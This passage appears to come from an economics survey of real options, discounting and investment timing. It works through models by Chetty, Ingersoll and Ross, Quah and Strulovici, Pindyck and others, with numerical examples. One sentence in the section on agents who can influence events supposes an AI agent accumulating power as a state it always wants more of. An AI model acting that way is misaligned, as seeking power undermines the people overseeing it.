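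In the perfect-signal example, the plant costs 100. If waiting also costs firms 1 next period, those that are more than 95 percent sure invest even at a zero interest rate, but investment still increases at first as the rate rises. If waiting costs more than about 5.7, lower rates always bring more investment.

### Scale, competition and time

In Chetty's basic model, each firm either builds one plant or doesn't. He also considers firms that choose how much to invest in each period, with diminishing returns. The result is the same, because a large firm with many projects, some more promising than others, behaves like an economy of small firms with one project each. As the interest rate rises from zero, the large firm starts its most promising projects first.

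Competition is a more serious challenge, since the option to wait is worth little if rivals take the profits. In Chetty's model, each firm sells its own product for one period before others copy it. The price falls as total supply grows, so late entrants get less. The most confident firms invest at once, even at a zero interest rate, to sell at the high initial price.

From there, investment at first rises with the interest rate if λ₁a is greater than λ₂. Here λ₁ is the chance of success of the least confident firm that invests now, a is the probability that this firm would invest next period if its product is good, and λ₂ is the chance of success of the least confident firm that invests next period. When the condition holds, a firm on the margin of investing today could expect a substantial profit by waiting, and a higher rate reduces the value of that profit.

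The condition holds if payoffs are uncertain enough. It fails if signals are perfect and enough firms enter, because next period's price then falls to cost and waiting has no value. The result also depends on firms having products or skills that rivals cannot copy immediately. If identical competitors could enter at once, waiting would have no value and only the ordinary effect of the interest rate would remain.

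Low rates can reduce spending even when firms have nothing to learn by waiting. Chetty gives the example of a firm choosing between a fast construction method with expensive materials and a slow one with cheaper materials. A low rate makes the slow method more attractive.

The ordinary effect of lower interest rates, which is to encourage investment, matters more over longer periods. Firms that wait learn less from each further delay, and many eventually invest. Total investment over several periods therefore peaks at a lower interest rate than investment in the first period alone. A rate cut can reduce investment this year and still increase total investment over the next five years.

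How firms respond also depends on whether they expect a change in rates to last. An unexpected rise is more likely to reduce current investment if it is temporary, because firms can wait for it to pass. If firms know that rates will rise later, some invest early to avoid the increase.

### Uncertain interest rates

A firm can also gain by waiting when only the future interest rate is uncertain. Ingersoll and Ross point out in *Waiting to Invest* (1992) that uncertain rates give even the simplest project an option value. The project they analyze in most detail costs a fixed sum at launch and pays a known amount T years later.

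Suppose such a project costs $350 and pays $1,000 after twenty years. The interest rate is 5 percent this year. Next year it will move to 3 or 7 percent, with equal probability, and stay there. If investors are risk-neutral, the $1,000 payoff is worth $403 today, so launching now gains $53. If the firm waits and launches next year, the payoff will be worth $554 at that time if the rate falls, or $258 if it rises. A firm that waits will therefore launch only if the rate falls, and this plan is worth $97 today. If the rate were certain to stay at 5 percent, the firm would have no reason to wait.

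The length of the project matters. A project that costs $350 and pays $444 after two years also gains $53 if the firm launches it now. If the firm waits a year, the project will be worth either $419 or $388, and the firm would launch it in both cases. Waiting is worth only $51, which is less than $53, so the firm should launch now.

Boyle and Guthrie, in *Cashflow Immediacy and the Value of Investment Timing*, explain this by splitting the value of waiting into two parts. The first is the value of committing today to launch next year whatever happens. Uncertainty raises this value because a fall in the rate adds more to a project's worth than an equal rise takes away. The second is the value of being able to cancel. In the twenty-year example, the first part is worth $53 and the second $44. They show that, for projects with the same NPV, both parts are larger when the cash flows are further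 away. Their proof assumes that short-term and long-term rates move in the same direction and that investors do not expect rates to rise.

Ingersoll and Ross conclude that investment depends on how uncertain interest rates are as well as on their level, and that a fall in rates need not increase it. In the twenty-year project, if rates are certain to stay constant, the firm should launch at any rate below 5.4 percent. If next year's rate will be two percentage points above or below today's, it should launch now only if today's rate is below about 3.5 percent. If the rate falls from a certain 5 percent to an uncertain 4 percent, the NPV of launching now rises from $27 to $139, but waiting is worth $155, so a firm that would have launched at the old rate now waits.

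Even predictable changes in the interest rate affect when a firm should invest. Alvarez and Koskela (2002), in *Irreversible Investment Under Interest Rate Variability*, consider a project whose value grows by 1 percent a year with certainty and does not depend on the interest rate. If the rate is permanently 1.5 percent, the firm should wait until the project is worth three times its cost. If the rate starts at 1.5 percent but rises toward 3 percent, the threshold is only 1.5 times cost in the fastest-moving case they calculate. For a project that starts at a tenth of its cost, this shortens the wait from 179 years to 110. A fall from 5 percent toward 3 percent raises the threshold from 1.25 to 1.5. Random fluctuations in the rate make waiting more valuable, and more so if revenue is also uncertain.

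Uncertain interest rates can also delay decisions to abandon a project. Dias and Shackleton (2005), in *Investment Hysteresis Under Stochastic Interest Rates*, extend the Ingersoll–Ross model to projects that pay a constant income forever unless the firm abandons them. The firm invests when rates are low and abandons the project when they are high. It does neither when rates are in between, and this middle range is wide even if sunk costs are small.

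### Expected time until investment

Thresholds and triggers give the level at which a firm should invest, but not how long it will take to reach that level. If V follows geometric Brownian motion and α is greater than ½σ², the expected time for V to reach the investment point H is ln(H/V)/(α − ½σ²) years. We can use this formula to compare the different assumptions about what stays fixed when the rate changes.

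For a project that is currently worth exactly its cost, with σ = 0.2, growth of 4 percent and a discount rate of 8 percent, the expected wait is 51 years. The table shows the effect of raising the discount rate to 10 percent.

| What stays fixed | Growth | Payout rate | Threshold | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (8%) | 4% | 4% | 2.78 | 51 years |
| Project value and growth | 4% | 6% | 2.26 | 41 years |
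| Cash flow and growth | 4% | 6% | 2.26 | 61 years |
| Project value and payout rate | 6% | 4% | 3.22 | 29 years |

The second and third rows have the same threshold but opposite effects on timing. When the cash flow is fixed, the higher rate immediately cuts the project's value by a third, so V has to grow more to reach the threshold. In the last row the threshold rises, but V grows fast enough to reach it sooner. If V starts at 2.5 times the project's cost, however, the same change lengthens the expected wait from 5.3 to 6.4 years.

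Gutiérrez finds that the effect of interest rates on investment also depends on volatility. A higher rate tends to encourage investment in high-tech industries and discourage it in mature ones. His conclusions still hold if firms can reverse their investments at no cost, so irreversibility alone does not explain why higher rates sometimes speed up investment.

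## General theorems on patience and delay

Each formula so far assumes a particular process for prices or values, and the models disagree about whether patience delays investment. In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) prove that for any process, a more patient agent stops later if two conditions hold. One of these conditions fails when a firm pays a sunk cost for a given stream of cash flows, which explains much of the disagreement.

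### Ranking agents by patience

People may not discount at a constant yearly rate, so Quah and Strulovici compare whole discount functions. Let A(t) and B(t) be the weights that agents A and B give today to a payoff t years away. B is more patient than A if the ratio B(t)/A(t) never falls as t increases. If A discounts at 10 percent and B at 3 percent, the ratio is (1.10/1.03)ᵗ, which grows by almost 7 percent a year. If rates vary over time, B is more patient when B's rate is at or below A's at every date.

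Some pairs of people cannot be ranked by patience. Someone who discounts at 2 percent for ten years and at 8 percent after that is neither more nor less patient than someone who always discounts at 5 percent, because the ratio of the first person's discount weights to the second's rises for ten years and then falls.

B is more patient than A in Quah and Strulovici's sense exactly when B chooses a larger, later payment over a smaller, earlier one every time A does, whatever the amounts and dates. This is one of several possible ways to rank patience. Benoît and Ok (2007) had already developed a family of rankings in *Delay aversion* and applied it to problems such as when to cut down a tree.

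### The theorem and its proof

In Quah and Strulovici's basic problem, an agent receives a payoff u(s) per unit of time until choosing to stop at some date τ, then receives a final payoff G(τ) and nothing more. The agent chooses τ to maximize the expected value of

∫₀^τ D(s)u(s) ds + D(τ)G(τ),

where D is the agent's discount function. Both u and G can be random. They can jump, follow a trend or depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent can learn about them along the way.

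Theorem 1 applies when G is never negative and the agent can stop at any time. Under these conditions, if two agents face the same u and G, the more patient one never stops before the other, however events turn out, and values the problem at least as highly. Kenneth Arrow and David Levhari had proved a version of this in 1969 for cash flows that the agent knows in advance.

A small example shows how the proof works. A project pays $5 now, costs $10 next year and pays $12 the year after, and its owner can quit at any point. At a discount rate of 25 percent, the last two cash flows have a combined present value of −$0.32, so the owner takes the $5 and quits. At 10 percent, their combined present value is $0.83, so the owner continues to the end.

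Now consider an owner with a rate of 3 percent. The proof starts from the plan of the less patient owner, whose rate is 10 percent. At each date, what remains of that plan must have a value of at least zero, or the owner would quit. Let T₀, T₁ and T₂ be the present values, at 10 percent, of everything from this year on, from next year on and from the last year on. They are $5.83, $0.83 and $9.92. Moving to 3 percent multiplies the three payments by weights w₀ = 1, w₁ = 1.068 and w₂ = 1.141. The plan's value at 3 percent is therefore

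T₀ + (w₁ − w₀)T₁ + (w₂ − w₁)T₂ = $6.60.

The weights rise over time because the second owner is more patient, and no T is negative, so the total is at least T₀. The patient owner therefore values the less patient owner's plan at least as highly as the less patient owner does, and the patient owner's own best plan is worth at least that much. The same argument applies at every later date, so whenever the less patient owner finds it worthwhile to continue, the patient owner does too.

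An agent who postpones receiving a positive final payoff G loses interest on it, and a patient agent loses less. If G is negative, the agent gains by postponing it, and an impatient agent gains more. The proof fails when G is negative because the two effects of patience then oppose each other.

### Search and experimentation

Searching for a job or a house is a stopping problem of this kind, because the searcher spends time or money while looking and receives the value of the chosen item at the end. Suppose the owner of a painting gets one offer a year, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100,000, and has no expenses. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the owner should accept any offer above about $64,000 and will wait for 2.8 offers on average. At 3 percent, the threshold rises to about $78,000 and the average wait to 4.6 offers.

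These numbers depend on a fixed distribution of offers, but Theorem 1 implies that a more patient seller searches at least as long as a less patient one even without that assumption. This holds if the seller learns about the market from each offer, if search gets cheaper with practice or more expensive as the best prospects run out, and whether or not past offers remain open.

Experimentation works similarly. A farmer earns $10,000 a year from a familiar crop. A new crop has a one-in-five chance of earning $15,000 a year and would otherwise earn $4,000, and one season is enough to find out which. Trying it costs the farmer an expected $3,800 this year. In return, the farmer gets a one-in-five chance of earning an extra $5,000 every year from then on. That chance is worth $10,000 today at a discount rate of 10 percent but only $3,333 at 30 percent. The farmer should try the new crop at any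 rate below about 26 percent.

Economists call the problem of learning about uncertain alternatives by trying them a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines with unknown odds. Peter Whittle showed in 1980 that when an agent has several uncertain alternatives and one safe one, and trying one uncertain alternative reveals nothing about the others, the agent spends as long on each as if it were the only alternative to the safe one. Quah and Strulovici use this result to apply Theorem 1 to each uncertain alternative separately, so a more patient agent experiments for longer on all of them. This conclusion can fail if the agent also chooses how intensively to experiment, since a patient agent may experiment faster and finish sooner.

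In these examples, the patient agent postpones settling for a buyer or the familiar crop. The farmer who tries the new crop is acting rather than waiting, so "stopping later" does not always mean doing nothing for longer.

### Applying the theorem to investment

McDonald and Siegel's problem fits the theorem. A firm with an option to invest receives nothing while it waits, so u is zero. When it invests it receives V − I, and it never has to invest at a loss, so G is the larger of V − I and zero. Theorem 1 then implies that a more patient firm invests later. The result no longer requires V to follow geometric Brownian motion, so V can jump or tend to return to a normal level.

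The theorem applies only if both firms face the same V. They do if the project's growth is fixed, but not if its payout rate is fixed. The theorem also doesn't cover Chetty's model, because his firms calculate the payoff from investing by discounting later revenue.

The case of fixed cash flows needs some rewriting. Suppose that a project yields a cash flow P(s) forever once the firm has paid I. A firm that invests at date τ gets the expected value of

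∫_τ^∞ e⁻ʳˢP(s) ds − e^(−rτ)I.

The cash flows after τ equal all the cash flows from today on, minus those before τ. The firm cannot affect the total from today on, so it can leave this total out of the comparison and maximize the expected value of

∫₀^τ e⁻ʳˢ[−P(s)] ds + e^(−rτ)(−I).

This is a stopping problem with u = −P and G = −I, where P is the cash flow the firm forgoes each year by waiting. The stopping payoff G is negative, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

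The theorem applies again if the firm takes on a lease instead of paying a lump sum. Once it invests, it must pay a rent of k a year forever. While it waits, it saves the rent and forgoes the cash flow P, so u is k − P and G is zero. The theorem then implies that a more patient firm invests later, even though its cash flows are fixed.

The table compares the three cases for σ = 0.2 and no expected growth, using the formulas from the earlier sections. The lease costs $4 million a year, which has a present value of $100 million at a discount rate of 4 percent.

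| What the firm receives and pays | Payoff while waiting | Payoff on investing | Does Theorem 1 apply? | Invests at, r = 4% | Invests at, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project with market value V, for $100 million | 0 | V − I, or 0 if larger | Yes | V = $200 million | V = $262 million |
| Cash flow P, for a rent of $4 million a year | k − P | 0 | Yes | P = $8.0 million | P = $10.5 million |
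| Cash flow P, for $100 million | −P | −I | No | P = $8.0 million | P = $5.2 million |

The triggers in the last two rows start at the same value and move in opposite directions as the discount rate falls. Paying $100 million at once is equivalent to paying interest on it forever, or $4 million a year at a rate of 4 percent and $2 million at 2 percent. The lower rate therefore has two effects. With the yearly cost held at $4 million, greater patience raises the trigger from $8.0 million to $10.5 million, as Theorem 1 requires. Halving the yearly cost then halves the trigger to $5.2 million. In this model the second effect is always larger, so the patient firm invests sooner.

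Riedel and Su (2006), in *On Irreversible Investment*, study fixed profit flows with similar generality. In their model a firm adds capacity over time and can never sell it, and they make no assumption about the process that drives profits. They find that the firm invests less when the user cost of capital is higher. This cost is the interest rate plus the rate at which equipment wears out, and it corresponds to the yearly cost in the lease example. They stress that the result applies to the sum and does not hold in general for the interest rate alone.

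Theorem 1 does apply to the decision to leave a business when the cash flows are given and leaving costs nothing. Quah and Strulovici's example is bankruptcy. Suppose shareholders collect an income that fluctuates with σ = 0.2 and no expected growth, owe creditors $1 million a year, and can walk away at any time. At a discount rate of 4 percent, they should default when income falls to $0.50 million. At 2 percent, they should tolerate larger losses and default at $0.38 million. With given cash flows and a sunk entry cost, a more patient owner in this model enters a business sooner and leaves it later.

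### Chores, fixed dates and uncertain discount rates

The simplest case of a negative stopping payoff is a chore that gets worse with delay, and Quah and Strulovici work through one in an earlier draft, *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (2010). Suppose a roof repair costs $1,000 today, the cost grows by 5 percent a year, and the owner must do it within ten years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, waiting ten years has a present cost of $1,212, so the owner should repair the roof now. At 8 percent, the present cost of waiting ten years is only $754, so the owner should wait. Amartya Sen made a similar point in 1975, that a more patient agent may stop polluting earlier.

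A higher discount rate makes it more tempting to postpone a sunk investment cost, as it does a chore, because both stay the same size when delayed.

The theorem also fails if the agent can stop only on certain dates. Suppose a contract pays $9 now and costs $10 next year, and the agent must take the whole contract or none of it. An agent with a 20 percent discount rate accepts, because the contract is worth $0.67 at that rate. An agent with a 5 percent rate declines, because it is worth −$0.52, so the more patient agent stops immediately while the other continues. If both could quit after the first payment, each would take the $9 and avoid the later loss. The theorem depends on this freedom to stop, which lets an agent avoid losses that no later gain makes up for.

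Uncertainty about the discount rate can also reverse the result. In Quah and Strulovici's example, a project costs 1 now and 2 next period. In the period after that, it either pays 21 or costs 4, with equal probability. Agent A halves the weight on payoffs each period, and the project is worth 0.125 to A. Agent B uses the same weights, except that in the bad outcome the last period gets a weight of one half instead of one quarter. B is at least as patient as A in every outcome, but the project is worth −0.375 to B because B gives extra weight only to the loss. The theorem still holds if the extra patience tends to coincide with higher payoffs.

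### Agents who can change what happens

The results so far assume the agent only decides when to stop. An agent who can also influence events may use that influence differently when more patient. Quah and Strulovici prove that the more patient agent still values the problem at least as much as the less patient one, provided the stopping payoff is never negative. They also prove (Theorem 2) that if the future depends only on the current state and date, the more patient agent continues in every state where the less patient one would. Even so, the more patient agent may stop sooner, by using its influence to reach the stopping point faster.

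Their example is a journey along a line from 0 to 10. The agent can move at speed 1 or speed 2 but cannot turn back. From 0 to 1, moving slowly earns 1 per year and moving fast costs 0.01 per year. From 1 to 10, the agent earns a large amount M per year at either speed, and beyond 10 the agent loses M per year. Every agent moves slowly from 1 to 10, which takes nine years, and then stops, so the only choice left is how fast to move from 0 to 1.

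When M is 3, an agent with a discount rate of 200 percent a year cares mostly about the immediate reward, so it moves slowly for the first 60 percent of the opening stretch and stops after 9.8 years. An agent with a rate of 30 percent hurries through the whole opening stretch to reach the better one that follows, and stops after 9.5 years. The more patient agent therefore stops first, which is the reversal that Quah and Strulovici describe.

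At still lower rates the pattern reverses again. An agent with a rate of 5 percent never hurries and stops after ten years. Hurrying brings the nine good years forward by at most half a year, which is worth little to someone who hardly discounts. According to a footnote in the paper, every sufficiently patient agent hurries if M exceeds 1, but this cannot be right, because at a rate of zero the slow agent earns 1 on the way and the fast agent loses 0.005, while both earn 9M afterwards.

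Theorem 3 excludes such cases by also requiring that, at any date and for any action, a higher state gives a higher payoff. The state must be a single number that moves continuously under the agent's influence and random noise, and the stopping payoff must be zero. Under these conditions, a lower discount rate leads the agent to push the state up harder. The state is then at least as high at every date, and the agent stops no earlier.

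The proof uses the fact that an increase in the state is worth more to a patient agent, since many of its benefits come later. When two agents are in the same state, the patient one therefore pushes it up at least as hard. Their paths start together and move continuously, so the impatient agent's path would have to meet the patient agent's before overtaking it, and the patient agent's push at that point prevents this. If the state could jump, one path could pass the other without meeting it, and the argument would fail.

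Capital is the standard example. Quah and Strulovici show, without assuming diminishing returns to investment, that a more patient economy has at least as much capital at every date, whatever shocks occur. An AI agent's power would be another example if more of it were always better for the agent.

The result also requires the stopping payoff to be zero. Suppose raising the state is costly, but anyone who has raised it above some level can collect a large prize on a certain date. A patient agent may do the work, collect the prize and stop. A very impatient agent may ignore the prize and continue indefinitely.

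### Investors who change their minds

Agents with a constant discount rate stick to their plans because the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as the dates approach. Many people, however, give special weight to the present. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 when day 30 arrives. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. A naive agent expects to follow today's plan, while a sophisticated agent expects to change their mind and plans around it.

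Suppose an investor can collect $100 today, $130 next year or $160 the year after, and gives every future payoff a weight of 0.7, however distant. Today, the $160 is worth $112, so a naive investor waits for it. Next year, the $130 will be available immediately and the $160 will still be worth only $112, so the investor will take the $130. A sophisticated investor foresees that waiting would mean getting $130 next year, which is worth $91 today, and so takes the $100. An investor who gave all three dates equal weight would wait for the $160.

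Grenadier and Wang (2007), in *Investment under uncertainty and time-inconsistent preferences*, build such preferences into a real options model. When investing brings a lump sum, the sophisticated investor invests first, because waiting is worth less to someone who cannot trust their own later decisions. The naive investor invests next, and the time-consistent investor last.

The comparison with a time-consistent investor can change if the project pays out over time. The sunk cost again acts as a chore, because the investor bears it immediately and receives the income later. Suppose a project costs $100 whenever it starts and brings in $150 over the following years. With a weight of 0.7 on everything after today, starting now is worth $5 and starting next year is worth $35. A naive investor plans to start next year, faces the same comparison each year, and never starts. A time-consistent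 investor with a low positive discount rate would start immediately.

Quah and Strulovici compare time-inconsistent agents by requiring the more patient one to be more patient at every date. Theorem 1 still holds for naive agents, because at each date they decide as if their current discount function were permanent. Sophisticated agents can behave differently. Suppose a project pays 1 now, costs 10 next period, and then pays 1 in each of the next eleven periods. Agent A always halves the weight on payoffs each period, so A takes the first payment and stops. Agent B has the same weights today but will become perfectly patient next period. B knows that it will then pay the 10 to collect 11 later, which makes the whole project worth about −3.5 to B today. B therefore stops immediately and forgoes even the first payment.

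B stops early out of fear of becoming too patient. People more often worry that a future self will give in to impatience. Quah and Strulovici say that an agent has decreasing patience if, for any two future dates, the agent becomes less willing to wait from the earlier to the later as the dates approach. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the standard models of time-inconsistent discounting, have this property. Quah and Strulovici prove that, of two sophisticated agents with decreasing patience, the more patient one stops later, at least when the stopping payoff is zero. In the introduction to their 2013 draft, they describe the more patient agent as stopping earlier, but they prove the reverse in the theorem.

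They also prove that a naive agent stops no earlier than a sophisticated one with the same discount function. Both get the same payoff from stopping today, but the naive agent overvalues continuing because it expects its future selves to follow the plan that looks best today.

Disagreement within a group has similar effects. Wei (2016), in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, considers a group that averages its members' discount functions. If half the members discount at 2 percent and half at 10 percent, the group gives a payoff in thirty years a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.17 if all members discounted at 6 percent. The divided group gives more weight to the distant future because the average there comes almost entirely from the members with the low rate. Its effective discount rate also falls as payoffs become more distant, which makes the group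 time-inconsistent.

Wei studies a real option on a project whose value follows geometric Brownian motion. A group that is more patient in Quah and Strulovici's sense invests later, and so does a group with more diverse opinions about the discount rate.

A sophisticated investor or group needs a rule that no future self will want to break, but Wei constructs an example in which the equations that should determine such a rule have no solution. Huang and Zhou (2018), in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*, show that at least one such rule exists when decisions take place at separate dates and impatience over a given interval declines as the interval moves further into the future. Under these conditions, one such rule is worth more than any other at all times.

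## Preserving nature while learning: irreversible losses and sunk costs

Environmental economists developed a theory of irreversible choice several years before McDonald and Siegel, studying land instead of factories. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop a tract of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. In both problems, construction destroys the land permanently, and better information about its value arrives only later.

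### A forest of unknown value

Suppose a government can develop a forest now or ten years from now. Over the first ten years, development brings $20 million more than preservation. After that, with equal probability, development is worth either $80 million more than the forest or $60 million less, perhaps because the forest turns out to protect a city's water supply. The government will find out which in ten years. If γ is the discount factor for the whole ten years, the two choices are worth, in millions of dollars:

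Develop now: 20 + γ(0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60) = 20 + 10γ

Preserve, then decide: γ(0.5 × 80) = 40γ.

Preserving is better if γ exceeds 2/3, which corresponds to a discount rate below about 4.1 percent a year.

A planner who replaced the uncertain $80 million gain or $60 million loss with its average, a gain of $10 million, would develop the forest at any discount rate. Henry proved that planners who use averages in this way take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

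Such a planner leaves out what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, the extra value that preservation has because information will arrive later. If the government expected to learn nothing, preserving the forest for ten years and then developing it would be worth 10γ. Since it will learn, preserving is worth 40γ, and the quasi-option value is the difference, 30γ. Adding this amount to the cost of developing now corrects the planner's mistake, so development goes ahead only if the first decade's $20 million gain exceeds 30γ.

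| Discount rate (per year) | Develop now | Preserve, then decide | Quasi-option value | Value of flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $28.2m | $32.8m | $24.6m | $4.6m |
| 4% | $26.8m | $27.0m | $20.3m | $0.3m |
| 6% | $25.6m | $22.3m | $16.8m | $0 |

A lower discount rate favors preserving the forest because the cost of waiting comes first and the loss that waiting can prevent comes later. If the forest's benefits lasted forever, a lower rate would also make that loss larger, whereas in the widget factory example it made the possible loss smaller.

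### Two option values

The value of flexibility, in the last column, is what environmental economists call the Dixit–Pindyck option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes it from quasi-option value, which is the gain from learning for someone who is going to wait anyway. The value of flexibility is the net gain from being able to wait, for someone who will learn. At a 6 percent discount rate, the forest has a quasi-option value of almost $17 million, yet the government should develop it, so a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify preservation.

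In the widget factory example, the quasi-option value is the $114 gain from avoiding a bad investment, and the value of flexibility (the Dixit–Pindyck value) is the $86 left after the net cost of delay. Fisher argued in 2000 that the two concepts were equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2003) found errors in his proof and showed that the Dixit–Pindyck value also includes a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delay when no news is coming, which is −$27 for the widget factory.

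The two values are equal when neither starting the project now nor committing now to start it later is worthwhile, because the only benefit of waiting is then the information it brings. If the widget factory cost $1,100, its NPV would be zero, and both option values would be $250.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) expresses quasi-option value as the smaller of the values of a call option and a put option, which is a right to sell. For the widget factory, the call is the right to build next year if the price rises, and is worth $386. The put protects a firm that has committed to building next year against a fall in price, and is worth $114, so the quasi-option value is $114. A firm that expected no news would commit to building, the better-looking plan, so news can help it only by letting it avoid the loss if the price falls. The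 paper concludes that quasi-option value has limited practical use. Traeger also considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the simpler guide to a decision, but prefers quasi-option value for showing how much of the case for waiting comes from learning.

### When learning favors flexibility

If a planner must develop either all of the land or none of it, the prospect of better information can never favor development, because once the land is developed the planner has no decision left to make with that information. But Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results about quasi-option value need changing when the planner can choose how much to develop.

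*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition. One of its examples is a planner who can pave some farmland for highways now and more later, but can never turn highways back into farms. Suppose one acre will be worth either $6,000 more as farmland than as highway next period or $4,000 less, with equal probability. If the planner will learn nothing in the meantime, leaving the acre unpaved brings an expected gain of $1,000. If the planner will learn which case holds, the planner can still pave the acre in the bad case, so the expected gain rises to $3,000. The prospect of better information is therefore a reason to pave less today.

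Epstein's condition concerns how this gain from keeping slightly more flexibility varies with the planner's beliefs next period. Better information spreads those beliefs out, so the planner is more likely to end up nearly sure one way or the other. If the gain is a convex function of the planner's probabilities, it is higher on average across the spread-out beliefs than at their average, so the prospect of learning favors flexibility. If the gain is concave, learning favors the less flexible choice. If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular probabilities and the kind of news.

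The condition can fail when the decision is how much to save. Money already spent is gone, so saving more today keeps more options open. In Epstein's model, a person spreads their wealth over three periods. The return on savings is certain at first and uncertain later, and news about the uncertain return arrives before the second-period decision. Epstein finds that the prospect of this news makes the person save less, even though this leaves them fewer options, if their relative risk aversion is above 1, meaning that doubling their spending cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half.

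Suppose the later investment is equally likely to quadruple in value or lose three quarters of it. Earlier savings earn no interest, and the person does not discount. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the person saves 71.1 percent of their wealth if no news is coming, and 70.3 percent if they will know the return before investing. With a relative risk aversion of one half, the same news raises saving from 71.9 to 73.8 percent. Information makes the person better off in later periods, which reduces the need to save for those periods. For the more risk-averse saver, this effect outweighs the incentive to save more. The discount rate changes how much people save in this model, but not whether news makes them save more or less.

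*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that learning favors flexibility in more cases than economists had recognized. It also confirms that learning does not favor flexibility when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, as Epstein's more risk-averse saver is.

Pollution that accumulates raises the same difficulty. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the harm depends on total consumption over two periods. If science will reveal how toxic the product is, people can adapt later, so they have less reason to consume less now. But their later consumption will also vary more with what they learn, which is a reason for caution. With constant relative risk aversion, the prospect of learning makes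 people consume less now only if risk aversion is below 1, and the estimates the paper cites run from 0.1 to 100.

The case for caution is stronger if people cannot clean up pollution later. In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues, with low risk aversion, better information cuts early consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 if people cannot remove the pollutant. With the logarithmic utility function common in climate models, information has no effect unless the inability to remove the pollutant restricts later choices. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning made little difference to policy in several climate models.

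### Emissions and sunk abatement costs

A society can make two irreversible mistakes in climate policy. If it keeps emitting and then learns that the damage is severe, it cannot quickly bring the concentration of greenhouse gases down. It also cannot get its money back if it scraps its coal plants and then learns that the damage is mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between emitting less to avoid the first mistake and investing less in pollution control to avoid the second.

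*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) summarizes a three-period model by Kolstad in which emissions stay in the atmosphere permanently. If pollution control involves no sunk cost, faster learning lowers emissions in the first period. If the cost is partly sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them.

The inability to remove emissions matters only if society might want to remove them. In that case, according to *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), it adds an option value to early action. Gollier and colleagues thought it rather unlikely that society would ever want negative emissions. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), also by Kolstad, simulated climate policy in a growing economy and found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases.

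Pindyck's own model combines both irreversibilities in one formula. Society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and can stop permanently at a sunk cost of $2 billion, or k = $6,667 per yearly ton. Each ton in the environment does damage worth θ dollars a year, and the stock decays at a rate of d = 2 percent a year. The damage θ follows geometric Brownian motion with no expected growth and σ = 0.2. Society should act once θ reaches

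θ* = β/(β − 1) × k × r × (r + d),

where β is the same root as in the McDonald–Siegel formula. Without uncertainty, society would act at k × r × (r + d), and β/(β − 1) is the extra margin for waiting.

| Discount rate | Break-even damage without uncertainty | Multiple for waiting | Damage at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $53.33 | 1.64 | $87.48 |
| 4% | $16.00 | 2.00 | $32.00 |
| 2% | $5.33 | 2.62 | $13.96 |

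A lower discount rate raises the multiple, as it does for a firm with fixed cash flows, but the break-even level falls much faster because lasting damage gets more weight. If each ton does $20 of damage a year, a society with a 4 percent rate should wait, while one with a 2 percent rate should act immediately.

A higher discount rate raises the trigger for acting because it lowers the present value of the avoided damage. Pindyck instead attributes the higher trigger to a more valuable option, arguing that the cost of acting lies in the future and a high rate shrinks its present value. But under his own formulas, the option is worth less at the higher rate. When damage is $10 per ton, the option to act is worth about $1.9 billion at a 2 percent rate and $0.2 billion at 4 percent.

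A lower discount rate does not always lead to earlier action, however. Pindyck notes that a sunk cost can be a commitment to yearly spending, such as the premium a power company pays for low-sulfur coal. Suppose stopping the emissions commits society to paying $80 million a year forever, which has a present value of $2 billion at a 4 percent discount rate. The table applies Pindyck's formula to both kinds of cost, for his long-lasting pollutant and for one that decays at 50 percent a year.

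| Decay rate of pollutant | Cost of stopping emissions | Damage at which to act, r = 4% | Damage at which to act, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $2 billion at once | $32 | $14 |
| 2% a year | $80 million a year | $32 | $28 |
| 50% a year | $2 billion at once | $288 | $182 |
| 50% a year | $80 million a year | $288 | $363 |

In the last row, the more patient society waits until damage is higher before committing to the spending. This is because most of the pollutant disappears within a few years, so little of the harm from emitting is irreversible, while the spending commitment is permanent. With yearly payments, the effect of patience reverses at a pollutant decay rate of about 4.5 percent.

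Whether acting or waiting keeps more options open does not depend on how patient a society is. Cutting emissions keeps a low concentration of the pollutant achievable but uses up money, while delay does the opposite. Patient and impatient societies give up the same options when they make the same choice, though they value those options differently.

They may also disagree about how uncertain the damage is. Pindyck puts plausible discount rates for climate policy between 2 and 5 percent, and argues that the plausible range for uncertainty is much wider. In his example with a 4 percent rate, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the trigger from $32 to about $60, and raising σ to 0.6 lifts the trigger above $100.

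These triggers apply when society must stop all emissions or none. Pindyck also considers gradual cuts, assuming that each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last and that damage grows by 1 percent a year on average. If future damage is certain, society immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000 and eliminates the rest over time. The first cut is smaller when future damage is more uncertain.

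## Evidence from firms and laboratory experiments

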